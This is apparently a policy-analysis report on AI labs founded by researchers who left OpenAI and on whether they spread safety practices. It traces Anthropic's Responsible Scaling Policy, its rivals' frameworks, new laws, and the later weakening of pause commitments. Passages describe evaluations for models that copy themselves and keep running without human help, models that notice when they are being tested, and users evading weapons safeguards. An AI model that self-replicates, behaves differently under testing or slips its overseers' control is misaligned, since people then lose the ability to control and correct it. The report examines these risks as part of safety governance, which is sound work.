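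Both conditions concerned authority, not rules about testing or release. But the arguments about safety and power overlapped, because anyone who thinks a technology is dangerous has good reason to care who controls it. A research chief who answered to the board, for example, could have challenged a launch that Altman wanted.

The journalist Karen Hao reached a similar conclusion in her book on OpenAI. She reports that Dario Amodei and others complained to directors that Altman had let dissenters believe they had a say in the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3 when he had already decided. One person who left with Amodei told her they had to go quickly because the group's own research on *scaling laws*, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power, implied that the cost of training a competitive model would keep rising. That would be a reason to hurry only if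 they intended to build frontier models, so the founders had apparently decided before they left that they would compete.

### What the trial added

Sutskever and Murati did not publicly cite safety concerns as a reason for leaving OpenAI in 2024. Sutskever wrote in his farewell message that he was confident the company would build safe and beneficial AGI, and Murati wrote in hers that she wanted time for her own exploration. Both were more critical under oath in Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its non-profit mission. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), the jury found that Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed his claims. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had put profit ahead of its mission.

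Fortune (2026) reported that Sutskever confirmed writing a 2023 memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Sutskever said he later backed Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). After Altman returned, an internal investigation cleared him of such charges, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*.

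These complaints are mostly about honesty. They bear on safety because a board that cannot trust its chief executive will struggle to check what he says about risk. In one part of his 52-page memo, Sutskever addressed safety directly. He accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's view of the deployment safety board, an internal body that reviewed models. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever admitted that he had heard this only from Murati. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo, the model in question, had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had opposed a review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

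According to the same deposition, Anthropic considered merging with OpenAI after the board fired Altman in November 2023. Anthropic initially expressed "excitement" about the merger, which might have put Dario Amodei in charge of OpenAI, Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. By Armstrong and colleagues' reasoning, a merger might have eased the race. Anthropic's interest also suggests that its founders objected more to how Altman ran OpenAI than to a large company building frontier models.

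OpenAI's chief futurist testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" at a company-wide meeting for questioning Musk's commitment to AI safety (Miller, 2026, *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting*).

### Anthropic's argument for building frontier models

Many people who share Anthropic's fears think it should not build the most powerful models at all. The company answered them in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), and Dario Amodei has added the idea of a race to the top. Together they make an argument with four premises:

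1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not any one careful company builds it.
2. Safety research needs access to frontier models.
3. A lab at the frontier can set norms for the industry and influence the law.
4. Rivals will follow the norms it sets.

The first premise was weaker in 2019 than it is now. Hao reports that even after GPT-3, Jeff Dean could not persuade Google's leaders to pool the company's computing power for one giant model, and that Meta's leaders turned down similar requests. Chinese companies treated large language models as one research project among several until ChatGPT succeeded. So when Amodei's team was scaling up GPT-2 and GPT-3, it was not obvious that anybody else would soon do the same. By 2021 the team had published its methods and OpenAI was continuing the work without them. The premise therefore supports the decision to found Anthropic better than the founders'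 earlier work. The premise also leaves out timing. Even if powerful AI is inevitable, a two-year delay would be valuable if researchers used it to make AI safer.

There is good evidence for the second premise, since some dangerous behaviour appears only in capable models. A small model, for example, may be unable to recognise that it is being tested and take this into account. But researchers could get access to capable models without owning a company that makes them, either by working at OpenAI or Google or by entering a lab as embedded evaluators. A company can also study a model without selling it. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. Staying at the frontier has since cost billions of dollars, and a company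 that needs that much money will find it hard to keep its models off the market.

OpenAI makes much the same argument. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recently argued that developers need more powerful AI to make later AI safe. If so, the premise gives every frontier lab a reason to continue but does not show why the world needed another lab.

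Amodei told Time that he hoped the Responsible Scaling Policy would push competitors to make similar commitments and eventually inspire binding regulation. Lawmakers do listen to labs that build frontier models (the third premise), but a lab can use that influence to weaken a law as well as to strengthen one. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of very large models to take reasonable care against critical harms. Anthropic opposed letting the state enforce the rules before any harm had occurred, arguing that the field had no established best practices. After legislators amended the bill, Amodei wrote to the governor in qualified support, which the bill's backers welcomed, but the governor vetoed the bill. Both Anthropic's expertise and its commercial interest in lighter rules gave its objections weight.

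The fourth premise leads to a prediction that can be checked against dated policy documents. But rivals can also copy a careful lab's advances in capability, and if they copy those faster than they copy its precautions, the lab's example makes the race more dangerous.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the good a new lab does also outweighs the racing pressure it adds. The argument also makes it hard to say when the lab should stop. Because its research and influence depend on staying at the frontier, the lab can defend almost any release as necessary to stay there. *Core Views* allows that safety may prove unattainable, in which case Anthropic would gather the evidence and raise the alarm, but it does not say how many failed attempts, or which failures, would be enough to reach that conclusion.

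### The case that the founders sped up the race

A safety campaigner argued in a 2025 essay that Anthropic's leading researchers had acted "in effect as moderate accelerationists", meaning that they had repeatedly sped up AI development while giving safety as the reason. He described the essay as a countercase rather than a balanced analysis.

His first charge concerns their time at OpenAI. When most researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot, Amodei proposed training GPT-3 on all ten thousand that Microsoft was about to supply. Some colleagues wanted to scale up gradually, but Amodei argued for scaling as fast as possible and then holding the model back, so that OpenAI would have time to make it safe before others caught up. Instead, OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, apparently against Amodei's wishes. Several future founders of Anthropic had also published the scaling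 laws, from which competitors learned that larger models would keep improving.

The researchers also wanted to move quickly because of *hardware overhang*. If AI development is slow while chips get cheaper, a later developer could suddenly use far more computing power, leaving society little time to adapt. Using the hardware early would make progress smoother. But according to the essay, buying chips leads manufacturers to produce more of them, so the overhang does not simply shrink. Altman could use the same reasoning, and he later sought investment from the United Arab Emirates to expand chip production.

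The second charge is that Anthropic's founding repeated the pattern of DeepMind and OpenAI, which attracted early money or staff from people worried about safety and then came to depend on a large technology company. Anthropic told investors in 2023 that it planned a model far more capable than any then available, and in 2024 it arranged with Palantir and Amazon to supply Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies. The author also argues that the company campaigns mainly about dangers it can address cheaply. Filtering out questions about biological weapons costs little, for instance, while paying writers for the books used in training could cost billions.

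On this view, no later good deed could make up for the acceleration. The author estimates that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, but acknowledges that this is a guess. Much of the evidence also predates Anthropic. If Amodei's team sped up the field by building GPT-3, it did so while at OpenAI, and might have sped it up further had it stayed. The charge relevant to breakaway labs is that Anthropic has intensified competition since 2021. The author is more cautious on this point, conceding that the company's early product features were no major advance and that it had released models less recklessly than OpenAI.

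The author and his opponents disagree most about what Anthropic's research is worth. He thinks almost any acceleration is too much because he sees no safety breakthrough that could justify it. An employee who joined Anthropic in 2021 replied that many of the essay's factual claims were wrong, and that Hao, on whom it relies heavily, was not a reliable source on the company. Another reader argued that if everyone worried about AI avoided frontier labs, people who cared less would do the same work after only a small delay. That argument is plausible for an individual researcher deciding whether to take a job, but less convincing for founders, who bring together a team, investors and computing power that might otherwise have stayed apart.

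Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, answered the charge that people like him had made the company possible. He wrote that prominent AI founders had no trouble raising money, and that without investors concerned about safety, Anthropic would probably have taken venture capital from the start, perhaps at a better valuation. He had the impression that the founders had not wanted profit to dominate their early strategy. He accepted that investments like his might have helped Anthropic recruit by signalling approval. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, had turned down a chance to invest partly to avoid sending that signal.

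Tallinn is probably right that others would have funded Anthropic, since investors have funded later OpenAI offshoots generously. This reduces the investors' responsibility but not the founders', because venture capitalists could not have funded Anthropic if nobody had started it. He granted that it was fair to criticise people who invest in AI while fearing it. His policy is to spend the proceeds on AI safety, and he admitted he was unsure whether such efforts do more good than harm.

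### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 with a complaint much like the one its founders had made about OpenAI. He had spent three years on the initial training of large models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not understood the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible (Nolan's report). Coxon thought this belief, the first premise of Anthropic's argument, had become an excuse for racing.

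Coxon moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts sincere, according to reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays a Wall Street Journal interview. But he concluded that no company could develop AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he expected it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners".

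*'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Two of its senior researchers replied to Coxon publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on *alignment* (making AI systems pursue what people intend), agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

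These replies support the carrier hypothesis in one respect, since staff of a company preparing to sell shares felt able to say this publicly. They are also awkward for Anthropic's founding argument, because after more than five years, much of that time with frontier models to study, its head of alignment research could not point to a plan for the systems the company was helping to bring closer.

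### Safe Superintelligence and the promise of no products

Sutskever responded to commercial pressure by co-founding Safe Superintelligence, a lab without customers. In a lab with products, work on the next release takes researchers and chips away from longer-term safety problems. Safe Superintelligence's founding statement (2024) argued that a single goal would free it from product cycles and management overhead.

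Having no customers removes one source of pressure on Safe Superintelligence to race. But the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model have no customers either and still cut precautions to finish first, and Safe Superintelligence has the same motive. It also depends entirely on investors, who may be more patient than customers but can refuse the next round of funding if a rival seems closer to superintelligence. Because the lab releases nothing, outsiders cannot test its models or compare its precautions with those of other labs.

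Anthropic's founders thought they needed a commercial product to influence the industry, while Sutskever thought a product would distort his lab's priorities. Both may be right, since a lab has few ways to change what customers expect of its competitors if it sells nothing, but may not stay careful enough for its safety practices to be worth copying if it depends on sales.

### The interests of the witnesses

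Nearly everyone who has testified about these departures stands to gain or lose from how they are described. Brockman's stake in OpenAI is worth about $30 billion, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist who testified about Musk's outburst, has a stake worth more than $10 million, The American Bazaar (2026) reported. Musk owns a competitor and has bid $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets. Sutskever and Murati run labs that recruit from the same small group of researchers as OpenAI. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who called the company's charter a "smoke screen" in a declaration for the lawsuit, works for Anthropic, Fortune (2025) noted.

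Dario Amodei has the most to gain from the account that Anthropic was founded over safety. Hagey reports that the company privately describes its brand strategy as being the "healthy alternative" to its rivals. Tallinn profits if Anthropic does well, whatever he does with the money. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before they vested, but he still owns equity in OpenAI.

Testimony is more convincing when it goes against the witness's interest. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic cut corners, although claiming that he had would have made his resignation more dramatic. Hubinger's admission could put off investors, although sceptics suspect that talk of extinction also advertises how powerful the products are. Amodei's memo and his terms for staying at OpenAI together make it likely that he sincerely worried about safety and also wanted more control.

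None of these people can say from experience what would have happened if Anthropic had not existed. Founders can honestly remember wanting to make the industry safer but be wrong that they did. Coxon worked at both companies and could compare how their staff talked about risk, but he never saw OpenAI without Anthropic as a competitor.

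## Tracing a safety policy from one lab to the next

The founders' recollections can't establish whether Anthropic changed what its rivals do, but dated documents can at least rule out some explanations. The frontier safety policy is the easiest practice to trace. Anthropic was the first company to publish one, in September 2023, and researchers have since compared it with eleven others. Successive versions also show which promises the companies later withdrew.

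### How the first policy worked

Anthropic (2023) modelled its Responsible Scaling Policy loosely on the American government's biosafety levels, which set stricter precautions for laboratories that handle more dangerous germs. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A chess program was at ASL-1 and needed no precautions. Claude 2, the company's best model at the time, was at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that could substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

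Anthropic attached numbers to the self-copying threshold, so it is the clearest example of how the company intended the policy to work:

1. Testers give the model a set of tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. The five provisional tasks included writing a simple worm for a network of undefended test machines and adding a feature to a web programming tool. The model gets ten attempts at each task and about $1,000 of computing per attempt. Testers use a version trained to be as helpful as possible, so that it does not fail merely by refusing.
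2. One success in ten attempts counts as a pass. A model that passes at least half the tasks triggers the threshold.
3. Anthropic checks whether its ASL-3 security is ready. That security has to make it unlikely that criminals or terrorists could steal the model's parameters, and expensive for a government to do so.
4. If the security is ready, Anthropic activates it and carries on training. If not, it pauses training and investigates. If it finds a false alarm, it has to write new tests and amend the policy before training resumes. If the danger is real, training stays paused until the security is in place.
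5. Before anyone uses the model, inside or outside the company, specialists spend at least dozens of hours on each dangerous subject trying to get harmful help out of it. Anthropic can deploy the model only if they fail.

The trigger was deliberately sensitive. If attempts are independent, a model that failed nine attempts in ten would still have a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of passing any one task. It would have about a 77 per cent chance of passing at least three of the five tasks, which would trigger the threshold.

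Anthropic also tried to make sure that a model could not become dangerous between tests. It planned to test after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power, and at least every three months. It wanted the warning threshold to be one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model just below the threshold could then grow fourfold before its next test and still be at only two-thirds of the dangerous level.

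The procedure depended on a promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever safeguards fell behind. Anthropic said it would manage its finances to afford a pause. To avoid what it called a race to the bottom, it added in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that did "not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe with AI, but Anthropic would have used it only in consultation with governments.

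Anthropic revised most of these details within 13 months. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the October 2024 version turned the self-copying threshold into a "checkpoint" that triggered more testing but not automatically stronger safeguards. The company had decided that the abilities it originally had in mind did not need ASL-3 protection. It also replaced the fixed tests with a general duty to argue that a model was far enough from danger, allowed six months between assessments instead of three, and dropped the factor of six because the science of testing could not support such precision.

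Some of these changes were reasonable corrections to a first attempt, and Anthropic says the three-month schedule had forced its teams to put the frequency of testing ahead of its quality. But a company that judges its own arguments has more room to reach a convenient answer than one that has to count passes out of five. The timing of a later revision also looked convenient, because Anthropic made it on 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. It narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, explaining that few employees could steal a model and that the biological threat came mainly from large numbers of users evading the safeguards.

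The release of Opus 4 is also the best evidence that the policy affected Anthropic's decisions. Anthropic could not show that the model was safely below the threshold for helping people with basic scientific training make weapons. According to *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of company policies, Anthropic therefore treated the threshold as crossed and released the model with ASL-3 safeguards.

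### How other companies adopted the idea

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Anthropic and other companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the RSP |
| November 2023 | Britain hosts an AI safety summit, after asking leading companies to set out their safety policies |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
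| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies agree at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies; four more join later |
| February 2025 | The deadline set in Seoul; Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI publish policies or drafts |

OpenAI graded each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's ability to act on its own. It graded models before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model that scored medium or below after safeguards, and continue developing one that scored high or below. Google DeepMind called its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and designed "early warning" tests to alert it before a model reached them.

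In March 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found twelve published safety policies and checked each for nine features. It repeated the comparison that December in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

| Feature | March 2025 | December 2025 | Policies without it in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
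| Security for model parameters | 11 | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on released models | 11 | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting release | 8 | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Stated timing of tests | 9 | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Accountability measures | 10 | 12 | None |
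| A process for updating the policy | 12 | 12 | None |

Rivals that only wanted to look careful would adopt the easy features and leave out the demanding ones. The table partly fits this prediction. Every company says it will update its policy and hold itself accountable, but a third set no conditions for halting development and five do not commit to drawing out a model's full abilities. However, eleven policies include protecting a model's parameters, which is expensive, perhaps because it also stops competitors from stealing them.

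The counts record only whether a policy includes a feature, so a company that will halt development at a defined test score counts the same as one that will consider halting if it judges the risk too high. The counts also don't show whether companies follow their policies. Among the breakaway labs, Mistral, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab are not on METR's list, although Mistral signed the Seoul commitments.

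### Did the other companies copy Anthropic?

The order of publication fits the idea that labs founded by departing researchers spread safety practices. OpenAI published its policy within three months of Anthropic's. *All the labs AI safety plans* says that these two policies and Google DeepMind's share the same "bones". Each company promises to test for dangerous abilities during development and to add safeguards before release. All three concentrate on biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research, and pay more attention to misuse by people than to models pursuing their own goals.

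Dario Amodei has described one way Anthropic might influence its competitors. When candidates join the company because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become "much more interested" in the practice. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thought this usually had good effects, but that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much the practice matters to them and so mislead the other company. Amodei also has a stake in the claim, and he does not say that the RSP spread this way.

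But the idea came from outside Anthropic. The company thanked ARC Evals for developing the framework that "inspired our approach" and for advice on the self-copying tests.

ARC Evals was the testing team that became METR, and METR also says it introduced the concept. Anthropic's acknowledgement is strong evidence that the idea came from ARC Evals, because a company that markets itself on safety would gain by claiming credit for it.

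The idea came from people who had left OpenAI, though not to found a competitor. Paul Christiano, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, left in 2021 and started the Alignment Research Center. Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI researcher, led its testing team and then METR. Neither organisation built frontier models. Departing researchers can therefore spread a safety practice without adding a competitor, which weakens the argument that someone had to found Anthropic for the practice to spread. But METR could not put the idea into practice itself. It needed a company with frontier models to go first, and we do not know whether OpenAI or Google would have done so.

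In May 2023, four months before Anthropic published its policy, researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and several universities jointly proposed that developers test models for extreme risks and use the results to make decisions about training and release. People who already agreed on this basic method would have written similar policies even if they had never read Anthropic's.

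Governments were asking for such policies too. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to the British government before the November summit, welcomed the government's support for the approach and stressed that the company was adopting its own policy "unilaterally". OpenAI announced in October 2023, a few days before the summit, that it was working on its own policy. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul commitments, and six more companies published theirs in the month of the Seoul deadline. This timing suggests that the later companies were responding mainly to governments, as DiMaggio and Powell's account of coercive pressure would predict.

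The wording of the later policies also suggests several sources. Microsoft grades its models from low to critical, as OpenAI did, and Meta uses a similar scale. Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds" resemble Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of its policy, includes commitments to publish "preparedness reports" and a "model spec", which resemble OpenAI's terms. Several of these documents look more like OpenAI's policy than Anthropic's, although a company can borrow Anthropic's method without its vocabulary.

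Anthropic plausibly influenced OpenAI's 2023 policy, because Anthropic's was already public and OpenAI's followed soon after. The case that it influenced the companies that published in February 2025 is much weaker, because they also had a deadline, METR's advice and two other policies to read. Anthropic probably led companies to adopt the practice sooner and showed that a company could do so while continuing to build frontier models. It is less likely that the industry has such policies only because of Anthropic.

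### Practices that began at OpenAI

Some of Anthropic's policy came from its parent lab, OpenAI. OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center early access to GPT-4 to test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources, and reported the results in March 2023. For its self-copying threshold, published six months later, Anthropic used tests developed with the same team. Anthropic added a defined score at which training would stop.

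Anthropic's original policy also mentions reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of the method in 2017. Anthropic's founders took it with them, as Klepper and Thompson's research on spin-offs would predict. The method makes models better at following instructions and more pleasant to use, so it has helped sell them as well as make them safer.

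The documents that accompany new models spread in a similar way. Google researchers proposed model cards in 2018, and OpenAI used the broader term "system card" for its report on GPT-4. Anthropic published a model card for Claude 2 in 2023 but a system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. Parent and breakaway labs have copied each other, so counting only the practices that Anthropic introduced would exaggerate its influence.

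### From voluntary policies to law

Frontier safety policies became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). This may be the most durable effect of the early policies, because a company cannot repeal a law the way it can withdraw a voluntary promise.

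California's Senate Bill 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that brought the act close to California's law.

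The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached. They may proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This is the closest of the rules to a pause commitment, although each company proposes its own standard of acceptable risk.

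None of these rules sets the minimum level of safety that reduces the risk in the racing model. California's law requires each company to keep the promises it publishes, so a company with a vague policy can comply more easily than one with a strict policy. The law may therefore discourage ambitious promises, although it makes modest ones more reliable.

Companies have responded by separating their legal duties from their voluntary plans. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how it meets the Californian and European requirements, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. Anthropic also covers laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. This lets a company promise more than the law requires without making the extra promises enforceable.

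Legal requirements can also bring back subjects that a company has removed from its own policy. METR's lists show that OpenAI tracked persuasion in March 2025 but had stopped by December. OpenAI's compliance document, however, covers harmful manipulation, one of the risks named in the EU's code. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*).

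The labs took different positions on these rules:

- **California:** Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed. OpenAI did not endorse it, and had asked the governor to treat companies that followed the European code or a similar federal agreement as complying with state rules. Meta set up a political fund to support Californian candidates who favoured lighter regulation of AI.
- **New York:** Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, criticised an early version of the RAISE Act as too broad. Anthropic and OpenAI both spoke favourably of the final law while asking for a federal one. Greg Brockman of OpenAI helped to fund a political group that campaigned against the bill's sponsor.
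- **European Union:** Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code of Practice. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Anthropic had little to lose from SB 53, since it already published a policy and would benefit if its rivals had to do the same. OpenAI also had a policy and stood to gain in the same way, but it did not endorse the bill. This is modest evidence that Anthropic, the breakaway lab, was more willing to accept regulation. However, Anthropic objected to SB 1047 and to the early New York bill. In November 2026 Amodei asked for more than any of these laws requires, including mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

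### How the promises to pause weakened

While legislators were turning the policies into law, the companies were adding conditions to their most demanding promises.

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | A footnote lets it lower its safeguards if another developer crosses a threshold without equivalent protection |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Its adoption of the framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" |
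| April 2025 | OpenAI | It may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | It separates its own plans from recommendations for the industry, which it will not promise to follow alone |
| After December 2025 | Meta | It replaces a promise to "stop development" at the critical level with conditions for continuing |

Anthropic made an exception for competitors in a 2024 footnote, before the other two leading labs did, but it was the last of the three to make its main commitment depend on what competitors did. The footnote left the general promise in place, and in May 2025 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

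Google DeepMind had presented its first framework as a step it was taking in the hope that other companies would follow. By February 2025 it was describing many of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry. *All the labs AI safety plans* accepts Google DeepMind's argument that some precautions work only if everyone takes them, but remarks that safety advocates might have hoped for a less conditional promise. OpenAI attached more conditions to its exception, saying it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

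Meta's change is harder to classify. Meta will still develop a critical-risk model only if the risks are "within acceptable levels", so it has changed the emphasis more than the rule. It also made other parts of its policy stricter. The new version covers loss of control over AI systems, and many of its thresholds apply when a model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, instead of only when it would "uniquely enable" one.

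METR's counts do not reflect this weakening. The number of policies with conditions for halting development rose from seven to eight during 2025, even though Google DeepMind and OpenAI made their commitments more conditional that year.

### What Anthropic put in place of its promise

Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the RSP on 24 February 2026. Anthropic still recommends strict safeguards for the whole industry, but it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The April revision, version 3.1, explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which companies each act sensibly on their own but produce a bad result for all. If one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic acknowledged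 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

The company still plans to maintain or improve its existing protections against the use of its models to make chemical and biological weapons, whatever other developers do. Its conditional promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or that had plausibly doubled the rate of progress in AI research.

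- If Anthropic is clearly ahead of every competitor with such a model, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will match them, and will delay until it can.

Neither promise applies when a rival with a similar model has weak safeguards, which is the case that matters most for racing pressure. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in that situation, but it has not promised to. If it goes ahead mainly because others pose similar risks, it must publish its reasoning and get approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its directors.

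Anthropic's promise to delay while it is ahead closely resembles what the leading team does in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and its reasoning matches Polborn's prediction that careful companies will loosen their rules. But the companies in these models know how cautious their rivals are, whereas Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions have been met, so it will have to rely on its own judgement.

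New public targets in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap now do some of what the old commitments did. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal of developing an internal method that would find at least as many ways around its weapons safeguards as all the participants in its public bug bounty. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached this goal in October, almost three months early. A dated goal with a published result is easier to check than a general promise to be careful. But Anthropic chooses the goals and judges whether it has met them, and it describes them as public goals, not hard commitments.

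### Could Anthropic have kept its promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the new version on the day of its release. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that he expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from "binding ourselves to the mast". He argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

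The original text supports only part of this. Anthropic could amend the policy with its board's approval. But the 2023 exception was for an imminent catastrophe caused by an actor such as a rogue state, and under the footnote on the race to the bottom, other companies' dangerous models were not an excuse. Anthropic did not add a warning about ordinary competitors until October 2024, so readers had grounds for taking the original promise as unconditional.

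The case for the change is strongest if a competitor would release an equally dangerous model the next month, because a pause would then hurt Anthropic and gain the public only a few weeks. An unconditional promise might also fail under pressure, because a company that expected a pause to ruin it could amend its policy or interpret its tests generously. A more modest promise that the company will keep may be worth more.

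On the other hand, a company that promises to pause only when it would lose little does not show rivals that it will accept losses for safety. If every lab waits for the others to pause, none will. Conditional promises could still work if rivals could quickly see whether each company was keeping them, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but rivals can't see this when the condition is vague and each company judges in private whether it has been met.

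Zvi also objects to the strategy behind the policy. He argues that Anthropic's race to the top also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that the standard at the "top" is still "woefully inadequate". He adds that a company can set an example from second place, so Anthropic does not need to lead in capability to have influence. If the company could keep most of its influence while slightly behind, the public would lose less from a unilateral pause than Anthropic suggests.

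Anthropic kept changing the policy after it dropped the unilateral promise. It lists revisions in April and May 2026, and another followed in July, with the section on competitors still in place. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the early training of its next one by six weeks. He called the six-week delay a proactive step and said that no security or safety risk had prompted it, according to Scripps News. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Under the 2023 policy, a test result would have triggered the pause, whereas in 2026 Anthropic's managers chose to pause and can choose when to end it.

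## Comparing the breakaway labs

If departing researchers carry safety practices with them, their new labs should be at least as careful as the ones they left. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison so far, grading nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published this edition in July using evidence up to 3 June, before the incidents of the summer.

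### How the reviewers awarded the grades

The institute's staff collected company documents, news reports and published test results, and sent every company a survey. Seven outside experts on AI safety and policy read this material and gave letter grades in six domains, judging each company against a fixed standard rather than against the others. Each reviewer graded the domains they knew best and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades, counting an A as 4, a C as 2 and an F as 0.

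| Domain | What the reviewers looked at | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests for dangerous abilities, including tests by outsiders | C+ | C+ | C+ | D− | F |
| Current harms | Safety benchmarks, privacy, past incidents, military use | B− | C | C | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | The published frontier safety policy | B− | C+ | C | D | F |
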